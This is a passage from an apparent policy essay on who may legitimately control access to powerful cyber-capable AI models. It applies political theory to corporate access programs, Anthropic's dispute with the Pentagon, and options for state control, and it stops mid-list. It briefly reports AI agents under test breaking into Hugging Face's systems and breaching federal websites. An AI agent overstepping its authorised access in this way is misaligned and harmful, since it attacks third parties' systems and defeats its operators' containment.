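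*Guardianship* is rule by a small group who are better qualified than everyone else. Plato gave the classic defense of it in the *Republic*, and Dahl finds versions of it in Confucius and in Lenin's theory of the party. True guardians would need to know what the public good is and how to achieve it, and be willing to put it before their own interests. Dahl thinks that probably no area of policy supports guardianship better than nuclear weapons, since few are as complex and none could affect so many people so badly.

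Dahl replies first that the hardest nuclear decisions are moral ones. May a state threaten a war that it would be monstrous to fight? Which targets may it aim at, when even an attack on military bases would kill millions of civilians? If its own cities have been destroyed, should it destroy the enemy's? Engineers and generals have no special training in such questions, and he suspects that their work may dull their moral sense.

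They can also be wrong about practical matters, because technical plans rest on nontechnical assumptions about how the world works. When the United States decided to put several independently targeted warheads on each missile, critics objected, mostly from common sense, that the Soviet Union would do the same. It did, and arms control became harder. By the time of Dahl's lecture, the Pentagon was suggesting that both sides return to single-warhead missiles. Dahl also mentions that in 1982 the warning center of the North American air defense command still lacked a reliable emergency power supply.

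Even perfect technical knowledge would not settle how much risk to accept. Dahl cites an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which a disease is expected to kill 600 people. One program will save 200 of them, and another has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Most people prefer the first program, but when the experimenters describe the same choice in logically equivalent words, most prefer the second. Sophisticated respondents switch about as often as naive ones. Dahl then imagines a choice between two nuclear strategies, one of which is more likely to prevent war but would leave virtually every American dead if war came, while the other is less likely to prevent war but would leave perhaps a quarter of them dead. He thinks no expert answer to this choice is possible.

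These arguments reduce the experts' advantage over ordinary voters but don't show that voters judge better. Voters, too, lack training in moral philosophy and change their answers when a question is reworded. Dahl's case for democracy therefore depends more on his argument about power. He cites Lord Acton's warning that power tends to corrupt and John Stuart Mill's that people are safe from others only so far as they can protect themselves. Authoritarian regimes all over the world have claimed to be guardians, but he says none has found a satisfactory way to select guardians, train them or remove those who turn out badly. Subordinates also distort the information that reaches these rulers. Dahl considers an imperfect democracy a misfortune for its people but an imperfect autocracy an abomination. Citizens can at least learn from the mistakes they make themselves.

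None of this rules out expert agencies. Dahl distinguishes authority that people delegate and can take back from the authority of guardians, which people could recover only by revolution. Schaefer (1986), in *Review of Controlling Nuclear Weapons*, reads Dahl as accepting that better-informed bodies must make some decisions for the public, but objecting to crediting them with better moral judgment as well. On this reading, Dahl sees the public's lack of information as the central problem.

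A gatekeeper for AI also has to make both kinds of judgment. How reliably a model writes working exploits is a technical question that a legislature should not settle by vote. Whether a power company should get the model before a hospital is a question about whose safety comes first. By Dahl's standard, an AI developer that answers both questions resembles a guardian because nobody delegated the decisions to it. It differs from a guardian because a legislature can still take those decisions away without a revolution.

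### Five tests

The accounts overlap enough to support five tests of a legitimate gatekeeper, though they differ too much to yield a single definition. The tests apply to companies, ministries and international bodies.

1. **Public rule.** A body with the authority to do so has made a rule about who may get access, and anyone can read it.
2. **Reasons.** The gatekeeper explains its refusals to those it refuses and defends its main policies in public.
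3. **Independent review.** Someone whom the gatekeeper does not control can examine its decisions and overturn them.
4. **Removability.** The people under the gatekeeper's power can replace it, or replace those who appoint it, by a regular and peaceful procedure.
5. **Regard for outsiders.** The gatekeeper takes account of people who bear the risk of its decisions but have no vote, and gives them some way to object.

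Democratic accounts support a public rule most directly, because citizens can judge only rules they know. Locke's account also supports one, since nobody can meaningfully consent to a rule that the government hides. The best support for requiring reasons comes from Buchanan and Keohane and from the philosopher Bernard Williams, who held that a state must first provide security and then justify how it does so. Independent review follows from Pettit's fear of arbitrary power. Dahl's and the other democratic accounts support making the gatekeeper removable, as does Locke's in cases of abuse. Regard for outsiders rests mainly on Buchanan and Keohane. Raz's account supports reasons and review only indirectly, as ways to find out whether people really do better by following the gatekeeper. Weber's account supports none of the tests, because he was describing people's belief in legitimacy.

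Raz and the democrats conflict most sharply. If a company's security staff prevent more harm than anyone else could, Raz's argument gives them some authority, whether or not anyone voted for them. A democrat would reply that people also have a reason to govern themselves, and that obeying experts they did not choose does not serve it. Pettit and the democrats can also disagree, since a tribunal that protects an applicant who was refused access may have to overrule an elected minister.

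A gatekeeper does not have to pass all five tests perfectly. For Buchanan and Keohane, an institution's claim grows stronger the more of their substantive conditions it meets and the more fully it meets them. They also allow for emergencies in which an institution falls short but every alternative is worse. Both ideas seem reasonable here. Competence is not one of the five tests because it belongs to the separate question of which arrangement is safest. It still matters to the right to decide, because a ministry that passed every test and then let a model's weights leak would have failed at the task that justified its power.

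### People outside the deciding state

Removability can work against outsiders, because a government that depends on voters has a strong reason to protect them first and may do so at the expense of people who cannot vote for it. Buchanan and Keohane regard this as a deep flaw of democracies as people usually understand them. With AI, a gatekeeper in one country may give defenders there a head start of several months while hospitals elsewhere run the same flawed software.

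Political theorists have proposed two principles for deciding who should have a say. The *all-affected principle* includes everyone a decision affects. The *all-subjected principle* is narrower and includes only those the decision-maker coerces. Van Buuren argues that both principles lead to the same conclusion for nuclear weapons. A nuclear war would affect the whole world, and nuclear threats already coerce the populations they are aimed at. A few states therefore govern everyone else in this respect, as an oligarchy would. Even allies under another state's nuclear protection have no adequate or consistent say in whether the weapons are used.

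The two principles can give different results for AI. A foreign hospital that the gatekeeper turns down is clearly affected but not coerced, much like a village downstream from someone else's dam. If the state that holds the model uses it to threaten other countries' power grids, the citizens of those countries are also coerced, and their claim becomes much stronger. So what outsiders can demand depends partly on how the holder uses its own access.

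Foreigners probably cannot demand an equal vote, because no institution exists in which they could cast it. Requiring every state's consent would not be a good substitute. Buchanan and Keohane object that it would give tyrannies a veto, and that a weak state's consent is hardly voluntary if staying out would seriously harm it. A gatekeeper can still offer foreigners more modest but worthwhile protections. It can publish criteria that do not exclude people simply for being foreign, hear foreigners' objections before it makes a rule, and let a foreign hospital appeal like a domestic one.

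### A private company with an atomic bomb

*AI's Oppenheimer Moment* (Torenberg, 2026) uses a vivid thought experiment to argue that companies should not decide. Torenberg writes for a16z, a venture capital firm, in response to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models. His view is an investor's, but the thought experiment can be judged on its merits.

In one thought experiment, President Truman is preparing to invade Japan in mid-1945 when a private company tells him that it has tested an atomic bomb and has two in stock. Truman wants to buy both, but the company is not comfortable with their use against cities. It offers a demonstration over an uninhabited area, or a bomb with a switch that disarms it near any population center. The company will keep its own arsenal and the ability to disable the switch, and it assures Truman that its executives can be trusted.

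The company does badly on the five tests. No authorized body has made a rule that lets it decide how the war may be fought. Nobody can review its decision, and the public cannot remove its board. It gives reasons, but only to the president. It does better on regard for outsiders, because it wants to spare the people in Japanese cities. Truman also claims to have them in mind, since he expects an invasion to kill even more Japanese, but neither he nor the company consults them.

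Torenberg's story combines two powers that we should judge separately. The first is the power to refuse a sale. If the company dismantled its bombs and built no more, it would only be declining to take part, and it would need little legitimacy for that. The second is the power to keep an unrestricted weapon while denying one to everybody else, which is much harder to justify and gives the story most of its force. The government also has a right to refuse. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, thinks the Pentagon could reasonably have turned down Anthropic's conditions because it did not want to depend on a private company to fight wars.

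Torenberg admits that the right answer for Truman is not obvious and that nothing guarantees that the US government will always be the best steward. But he argues that anyone who objects to the government having the weapon must explain why someone else deserves that power, and that until then "America is all we have." The demand is fair, but it applies to the president as well. His right to decide is not unlimited just because the company has no such right. Congress could pass a law against using the bomb on cities, which would legitimately bind him to the same condition that the company had no authority to impose.

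David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute makes a more careful case for the state in Open Forum's *Gods and demons*. He argues that companies exist primarily to sell products and earn returns for investors, while a state exists to serve all its people and, if it is democratic, answers to them. A state can therefore have a legitimacy that companies, as we now understand them, cannot. Wroe finds the Pentagon's claim to decide how it uses AI defensible for now, where the military is accountable to civilian democratic oversight. The state's advantage therefore depends on whether that oversight works.

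### An elected government with a secret rule

Now suppose the gatekeeper is a ministry in a democracy. The government won a fair election and has given the ministry secret criteria for access to dangerous models. A hospital applies, waits three months and receives a one-sentence refusal. The hospital does not know whether the ministry doubts its security, prefers a competitor or has confused it with another hospital.

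Voters can still remove this government, but they cannot judge its decisions on access. The history of nuclear secrecy suggests what may follow. Van Buuren reports that the US government denied accidents with its weapons and greatly understated the cost of its arsenal. US nuclear documents take an average of 57 years to become public, too late for voters to punish anyone for what is in them. The officials who decide what stays secret can also use secrecy to escape scrutiny, and outsiders cannot easily tell when they do.

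Some secrecy is still justified, since a ministry should not publish unrepaired flaws or the details of how it catches false applications. Van Buuren argues that secrecy can be acceptable in a democracy if the public knows its purpose and scope, can discuss it and eventually sees what the government withheld. Under that standard, the ministry could publish the criteria for access, the number of refusals and the way to appeal, because criminals would learn little from them. Buchanan and Keohane argue that an institution is presumptively illegitimate if it persistently withholds the information outsiders need to assess it. A court that hears appeals in private would help the hospital, but not the voters.

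So a company that publishes its criteria and explains its refusals might do better on some tests than this elected government. But the government's defects are easier to fix. A minister could publish the list tomorrow, while a company would have to become a different kind of organization before the public could vote out its board.

### A competent autocracy

The hardest case is a dictatorship that controls access to powerful AI systems well. Its agency has gone ten years without a leak or a major attack, publishes its criteria, and usually gives reasons for its decisions. But those decisions are final, and the country's people cannot remove the ruler.

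For Hobbes, keeping people safe would be enough to give the agency authority. Raz's argument also gives it some authority, at least over a software maintainer who does less harm by following its instructions, but a dissident whose encrypted messages the agency can read has no such reason to obey. Williams would consider safety necessary but would also want a justification that the agency could offer to the people under its power. Locke would look for their consent and find no reliable sign of it, because they cannot safely refuse.

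Other countries might still have good reason to tolerate the agency's control. If the only alternative were a civil war in which several factions seized the weights, it would be reckless to undermine a regime that kept them secure. That reason would last only until a better arrangement became feasible.

The record is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the regime decides which incidents become public and may have hidden several during ten quiet years. A ruler who has behaved well for ten years can still change his mind, or die and leave the model to a successor, and nobody would be able to take it away.

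## Companies deciding who gets access

In 2026 two US companies set up formal programs to control access to their models. Anthropic let selected organizations use its model Claude Mythos Preview to search for flaws in their own software, and OpenAI vetted security professionals for its Daybreak program.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced its program, Project Glasswing, on April 7, 2026. The company considered Mythos Preview better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and it did not plan to release the model to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. That flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD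 just by connecting to it. Anthropic expected such abilities to spread soon and wanted defenders to have a head start.

Access to the model was "invitation-only", according to Anthropic documentation quoted by the AI vendor WaveSpeed. Anthropic named eleven partners, all based in the United States: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software. Once the free use ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens they sent to the model and $125 per million tokens it generated.

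In June Anthropic added about 150 organizations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. The criterion, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), was that a successful attack on the organization's code could be catastrophic. For most members, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The Financial Times named Samsung, the New York Stock Exchange and NATO among the new members, according to SC Media's *Anthropic grants Mythos access to 150 more organizations, plans wider release*.

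This is a sensible way to choose whose software to repair first, because one repair to a widely used product protects all of its users. But a regional hospital cannot meet the criterion, since an attack on it would harm thousands of people, not 100 million. The hospital has to wait for the makers of its software to find and fix the flaws, and then install the repairs. Anthropic conceded that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, but its program then had about 200 members. Jim Sherlock of the security firm ProCircular told SC Media that everyone else was "still outside the club".

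Members also had to accept limits on what they could share about their findings. One critic objected that no contract should stop anyone from warning others about urgent risks, and Anthropic later relaxed the limits, as Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* describes.

Between April and July, members used Mythos models to find at least 129,000 verified flaws. Anthropic found another 5,500 in open-source software by October, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026), and more than 33,000 of the combined total have so far been rated high or critical severity. Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher, because only some members supplied data. These are the company's own figures, and they don't show how many of the flaws were fixed. Anthropic said in June that the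 bottleneck was checking, disclosing and repairing what the model found.

### Applying for access

In October 2026 Anthropic merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program, which takes applications from paying customers. OpenAI had started its own vetting program in February, and in April it planned to extend the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. That program is now part of Daybreak. Both companies sort applicants into tiers.

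| Tier | Who can apply | Main work it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organizations and individuals | Responding to attacks, studying malicious software, checking whether flaws are real |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organizations | Test attacks with the owner's permission, writing exploits |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organizations | Test attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
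| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organizations and individuals | Reviewing code, studying malicious software, checking repairs |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organizations | Test attacks and exploits, with models trained for hacking |

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists the evidence an applicant needs. An individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A security firm that wants Red Team Access can cite a recognized accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without either can still qualify if it has existed for at least a year, employs two certified testers and can show recent work. The company limits Red Team Access to 75 people per organization and Specialized Access to 25, and it reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government. It also keeps records of what most approved users do to check for misuse.

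OpenAI asks individuals for identity checks, a paid account and a physical security key. It then weighs the risk, the intended use and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. Applicants will find that last factor much harder to predict than whether their security key qualifies. OpenAI's newest hacking model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires separate approval even for organizations that already have Daybreak Red.

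The new rules let in some people whom Glasswing left out. A volunteer who maintains free software can now apply to either company without an employer, and a hospital's security team can apply for Defense Access. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days. But an independent researcher, however skilled, cannot apply for the tiers that allow exploit writing, and a security firm that wants to use Claude for its clients needs a second approval. OpenAI also offers subsidized access to nonprofits, operators of critical infrastructure and open-source maintainers, but does not guarantee it to any applicant.

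Of the five tests of a legitimate gatekeeper, the programs do best on having a public rule, although the companies wrote these rules themselves. They do poorly on independent review. An applicant Anthropic refuses can reapply after seven days, but the new application also goes to Anthropic. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies.

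### The case for companies

Developers know their own models best. Before Anthropic opened its access tiers, it tested what each would let a user do by having Claude Opus 5.5 attempt ten simulated multi-step hacking operations, five times each. Under the ordinary safeguards, filters blocked all 50 attempts at the first request. The model completed 4 attempts under the Defense Access settings and 34 under the Red Team Access settings. A ministry designing such tiers would have to ask the developer for this information or build the same expertise. The test does not show whether Anthropic can recognize a criminal who applies with convincing documents, and a government with police records might be better at that.

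Companies can also act quickly. Glasswing grew from about 50 members to about 200 in two months, partly because no one had to consult the people affected. A legislature would probably have taken longer. Detailed reviews are slower, and Anthropic says it currently misses its two-week target for decisions on Red Team Access.

Competition gives applicants some protection. A hospital that Anthropic turns down can try OpenAI, whereas it usually has only one government to ask. Prices have also fallen. Anthropic charges $8 and $40 per million tokens for Mythos 5.2, about two thirds less than it set for Mythos Preview in April, though the cause may be cheaper computing as well as competition. But companies can compete by accepting less trustworthy customers. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies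 could release their models without safeguards against misuse.

The last argument is that companies have no police or army. They cannot arrest the people they turn down, and a government can punish them if they do harm. California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its testing practices in November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). OpenAI called the suit unfair. A national government is usually harder to hold accountable in court for its mistakes. But a model that can break into power grids is itself a means of force, and its developer can run it without safeguards. The lack of an army is therefore less reassuring for the developer of such a model than for a steel company.

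### The case against companies

Nobody elected the people who drew up the Glasswing list, though their choices affected hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic seems to recognize some of this problem. When it launched the program, it suggested that an independent body with members from business and government might eventually be best suited to such work.

Companies also earn money from the access they grant. Three of the eleven launch partners, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also sell access to Anthropic's models. These three run so much of the world's software that any gatekeeper would probably have included them, so their selection does not show that Anthropic favored them. But outsiders cannot check how much the business ties counted. Anthropic listed its shares on November 19, 2026, at a value of almost $2 trillion, and having public shareholders may increase the pressure to sell. But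 the company gave up sales by keeping Mythos Preview from the public, so profit does not explain everything it did.

The most damaging argument against letting companies decide who gets access is that they may not be competent to contain dangerous capabilities. Many people would accept an unelected company with a commercial interest controlling access if it reliably contained those capabilities, but OpenAI failed to do so in July 2026.

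An *agent* is a model that carries out a task over many steps on its own, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. The Next Web reported that agents OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems, and Hugging Face had to defend itself.

Vetting customers could not have prevented this, because OpenAI was running the agents itself. An authorized-access program protects people from some users, but they still have to rely on the company that holds the model to contain it. Hugging Face had no say in whether OpenAI ran that test or how well it isolated the agents.

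The attack weakens the claim that developers should decide alone because they understand their models. Developers do understand their models better than anyone else does, but one of the leading developers still failed to contain agents it was testing. The attack does not show that a government would have done better. A ministry running the same evaluation would need the same kind of isolation, and might hire the same engineers to build it.

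### Anthropic and the Department of War

Access programs are mostly for customers who want to defend their own systems. In 2026 Anthropic also tried to limit what a government could do with its models.

The Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, began using Anthropic's model Claude in March 2025 under a special policy for government customers. In September 2025 it demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of the model. Anthropic says it agreed to drop all but two of its restrictions, according to a summary of its court petition in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. It would not allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a human decision.

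The talks failed. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company "cannot in good conscience accede to" the demand. After Amodei refused to back down, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic in February 2026 of endangering national security. On March 4, Hegseth sent two notices designating Anthropic a *supply chain risk*, each under a different procurement law. The government normally uses this label for companies with ties to foreign adversaries. The designation stops defense contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

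Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. In August Judge Rita Lin in California struck one down. She found that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticizing the government, in violation of its First Amendment right to free speech. She saw no articulable basis for believing that the company would sabotage its model.

On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law covers products that someone could "otherwise manipulate", which the majority took to include arranging, operating or controlling them. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, so on this reading it manipulates its own product, even if it does so openly and for good reasons. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority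 had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions". But it held that the law depends on what Anthropic does, not why. On that basis, the judges said they did not disagree with the California ruling.

Parts of the majority's reasoning look weak. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the government's version of Claude after delivery. The court found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates, as almost any software supplier could. It also relied on cases in which the model had refused tasks, although Anthropic had since resolved them. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, did not think Congress meant "supply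 chain risk" to include a contractor honestly and openly enforcing its restrictions.

Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he skipped the legally required notice and chance to respond. The majority had considered such lapses harmless because a hearing would not have changed his decision. The government opposed the request on November 18. Two days later the court had not decided, and the designation remains in effect for now. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to grant the request because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

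### Whether a company may overrule an elected government

The department's best argument is that decisions about national defense belong to a government that voters can remove. A company that limits how the military may use its model makes some of those decisions itself, without being accountable to voters.

Both sides accept the first premise, at least in general. Amodei agrees that the military, not private firms, must make operational decisions. He says Anthropic's exceptions concern broad areas of use, so the company would not approve or reject particular missions. But whether to use autonomous weapons at all is also a decision about defense, and arguably a bigger one than whether to approve most missions.

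The second premise, that limiting a sale amounts to deciding, is weaker. If a shipyard refuses to build submarines, the navy can still get them as long as another yard will build them. The government still decides what the country's navy looks like, because the shipyard has only decided what its own workers do. Anthropic's two limits work the same way if the department can buy a comparable model elsewhere.

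A refusal in the middle of an operation would be more serious. A commander who relies on a model needs to know what it will do, and an unexpected refusal could get people killed. The majority feared something like this. But this risk is mainly a reason for the department to insist on clear terms and thorough testing, or to choose another supplier before it depends on the model. Anthropic stated its two limits before the contract dispute ended, so the department can hardly have been surprised by them.

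Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, describes much wider limits than Anthropic's petition does. He told CNBC in November 2026 that Anthropic's terms rule out managing battles and developing weapons, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Nearly every military supplier supports weapons development, so a model under those terms would be of little use to the department. He may have been describing the company's standard terms rather than its last offer. If he is right about the offer, the department had an excellent reason not to buy, but it could have ended the contract without stopping other companies from using Claude in their work for it.

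It is also unclear how far the demand for all lawful uses was a decision by the elected government. Voters chose the president, who appointed the secretary, but the demand was a contract term, not an act of Congress. The department has a democratic mandate, though a less direct one than a vote in Congress would have given it. Judge Lin's finding weakens its position further. Voters can control a government only if people can criticize it without being punished, so officials who punish a critic undermine the democratic control they appeal to.

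### Whether "lawful" is a sufficient limit

Anthropic's defenders can answer that a supplier is free to refuse to help, and that a promise to obey the law means little when the law does not yet address what the technology can do.

Suppose, for example, that the law lets an agency buy the location records of people's phones without a warrant. When analysts had to read the records themselves, the agency could follow a few hundred suspects. With a capable model it can follow everyone in the country, and each purchase is still lawful. The law allows this only because legislators didn't forbid something that had been impractical. The agency's lawyers would also be the first to judge whether a use is lawful, and if the program is secret, a court may never review their opinion.

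Law can lag behind capability, which is a reason for Congress to update it. Until then, a company has good reason to stay out of a use it finds wrong, but no right to settle the question for the whole country. OpenAI takes roughly this position in public. It supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses and says that companies should help inform such decisions, "not make them alone".

Anthropic's two limits also rest on different kinds of judgment. Amodei argues that today's models are not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. This is a technical judgment on which a developer has real expertise, but the department could test it, and it may become outdated as models improve. The limit on mass surveillance rests on a moral and political judgment about how much a government should know about its citizens. An AI developer has no special authority on that question, though it can decline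 to take part, as any supplier can.

### When refusal comes close to a veto

A company's freedom to refuse depends on the buyer having another supplier. When there is only one supplier, its refusal has much the same effect as a law against the use, but without a legislature's approval. The Pentagon case shows roughly how close Anthropic came to being the only supplier.

The department could not replace Claude immediately, and used it to support operations in the war with Iran even after the talks collapsed. In September, half a year after the designation, officials expected to move all classified AI work to other suppliers by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Anthropic's refusal was therefore difficult and slow to get around, but it did not give the company a lasting veto.

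The companies could still have a collective veto. OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts also rule out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons. If every developer of a good enough model refuses the same use, the department has no alternative supplier, even without an agreement among the companies. It could fall back on open-weight models, but the best of these lag by about half a year in hacking and come from China. OpenAI's terms also make it harder to believe that Anthropic's two limits were intolerable in themselves. But the two companies' contracts may differ in wording and in who decides whether a use is prohibited.

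A private veto is more dangerous for ordinary applicants than for the Pentagon. If Anthropic and OpenAI both refused to sell to the government, Congress could still fund a state-owned model or require them to sell. The executive can put pressure on a company long before Congress acts, as it did with the June 2026 export-control directive against Anthropic's models. A hospital that both companies turn down cannot pass a law, build its own frontier model or blacklist either company.

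## The argument that state control reduces risk without removing it

A hospital that both companies turn down could still ask its government to intervene. Governments can intervene more or less forcefully, from examining a model before its release to taking over the company that built it.

### Forms of state control

The mildest form is *testing before release*, in which government evaluators check models for dangerous capabilities. Under the voluntary arrangement the US government set up in June 2026, officials learn what a model can do, but the developer still decides whether to release it. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* calls this state access without formal state control. Testing gives the government much more power if the law requires it and officials can act on the results. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines such a law.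 Agencies, or outside organizations they license, would test frontier models, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The government could then block models it judged unsafe, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), so passing the test would amount to getting a license.

Under *approval of users*, the developer keeps the weights, but the government decides who gets access. Officials therefore still have power over each applicant after release, as they already partly do in Anthropic's highest tier.

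An *export control* bars a company from supplying a product to some or all foreigners without a license. It restricts access by nationality or location, regardless of what people want to do with the model. A developer that cannot reliably tell where its customers are may have to shut out domestic ones too. Governments also apply export controls to advanced chips, which limits the models that foreigners can train for themselves.

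An *equity stake* makes the government a part-owner. The US government already owns 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* that by June 2026 President Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders were both open to partial government ownership of AI companies. In July the Financial Times reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had suggested that leading AI companies give US sovereign funds 5 percent of their equity (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). When an interviewer asked Trump in September why the government did not take shares in the frontier developers, he answered, "I might," but ruled out nationalizing them (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*).

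The control a government gains from a stake in an AI company depends on the votes attached to the shares. A small stake without votes gives the government part of the profits but no say over who may use a model. A government that shares in a company's profits may hesitate to investigate it, so Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, proposes putting the shares in a separate public fund with limited voting rights or none. A stake held this way would not restrict access to the company's models.

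*Compulsory orders* tell a company what it must do with its models. The main US law for issuing them is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which President Biden used in 2023 to make developers report safety tests and large computing clusters. jhallard writes in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that the Department of War threatened in February 2026 to use the act to force Anthropic to change its terms of service, and that it is still unclear how the act could have applied.

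Under *full ownership*, or nationalization, the state takes over the company and its weights. Ackerman (2026) demands this in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* because he regards AI as a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. A takeover would raise hard questions about compensation, liability and the constitution. It might also damage the company, because officials cannot easily make researchers stay. The Cairo Review warns that a nationalized Chinese lab that lost its best people could fall behind even with privileged access to computing power.

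The same article predicts that the US government will tighten its control in stages and take over a lab only if milder measures fail or a crisis occurs, such as a Chinese breakthrough. China's government has less need to own its AI companies because it can already steer them through registration rules, state purchasing and the allocation of computing power. Formal ownership is therefore a poor measure of government control.

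### The case for the state

Ackerman's comparison with weapons suggests why many people would rather trust the state than a company. There are four reasons, each partly true: the state already holds the means of force, it can punish misuse, it has experience keeping secrets, and in a democracy it answers to voters.

A state with an army and a police force gains comparatively little from one more means of attack, whereas the same model could make a company or a gang dangerous in a new way. Democracies also have long-standing rules for how the state uses force, such as civilian command of the military. But a state has more occasions to use the model. The Cairo Review mentions reports from June 2026 that the US National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, presumably for future attacks. The model also adds to the power a state already has.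 A government that can switch off a neighbor's power grid may be readier to invade, and leaders who no longer depend on soldiers' obedience may find it easier to seize power at home.

The state's power to punish is a good reason for it to enforce the rules. A company can close a criminal's account, but only the state can put the criminal in prison, and it can do that while a company holds the model. If the state held the model, it would have to punish its own misuse. Stan reports that when an interviewer raised reports that OpenAI's agents had breached federal websites, Trump threatened AI companies with penalties that were "not going to be acceptable to them". If a government laboratory's agents broke into a company's systems, officials would have to decide whether to penalize their own colleagues.

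Herd (2025), in *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, judges that government controls slowed the spread of nuclear weapons dramatically and of missile technology moderately, but failed to contain cryptography. Materials probably explain much of the difference, since a bomb needs scarce ones and an encryption method is only mathematics and code. Frontier AI resembles both, because a state can track the chips used for training but a thief can copy the finished weights. A state would therefore probably be better at limiting who can build a frontier model than at containing one that has leaked.

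Voters can hold a democratic government to account only for what they find out. Herd quotes another online writer, Dave Kasten, who distinguishes US national security officials who have carefully managed nuclear deterrence for decades from those who resemble the officials behind Iran-Contra. In the 1980s, the Iran-Contra officials secretly sold arms to Iran and passed some of the money to Nicaraguan rebels, although Congress had restricted such aid. They served an elected administration and still broke the law. Many states are not democracies, and if states come to hold powerful AI, autocracies will be among them.

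Herd adds that governments are usually more patient than companies. A ministry has no quarterly results to report and could hold a model back for a year of testing. But it might stop waiting if it learned that a rival state was about to finish a comparable model. Herd worries that a race between governments would be worse than the present one between companies, because some of those governments have fought each other.

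### Thierer's case against government control

Adam Thierer rejects both full and partial nationalization in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the R Street Institute, a US think tank that favors free markets. He calls outright ownership "hard" nationalization and equity stakes or profit-sharing deals "soft" nationalization. The plans he opposes include Sanders's proposal that the government own half of each large AI company. He thinks they all share the dangerous premise that AI is too important to leave to competitive markets and decentralized experiments.

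Thierer mainly argues that an economy discovers what works through competition, because nobody knows in advance which designs and companies will succeed. Once the government co-owns AI systems, officials have to decide which companies to support, which technical solutions to develop and which uses to allow, and he expects the market to stagnate. He also believes the history of government control over communications technology shows its dangers to free speech. He would rather deal with AI's problems through broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

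This is a strong argument against full ownership, and it applies to safety as well as to products. If one agency ran all frontier development and chose a poor way to isolate its AI agents, no competitor would be trying a better one.

The objection that government control means picking winners is weaker against narrow limits on dangerous capabilities. A government can require developers to block anonymous accounts from using their models to write exploits without deciding which developer should win. Thierer's broad taxes could spread the wealth from AI, but they would not stop a criminal from using a model. A general rule requiring every developer to vet the users of its most dangerous models would fit his preference for rules that apply to everyone, but it would still be government control over access.

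### The argument in four steps

Neither the case for the state nor Thierer's case against it settles how state control would change the risk of a catastrophe. The central argument about that risk has four steps:

1. The fewer holders a dangerous capability has, the fewer chances there are for someone to misuse it.
2. The states that keep it can still make mistakes, race one another or abuse it.
3. Each of them can do more harm with it than a private user could.
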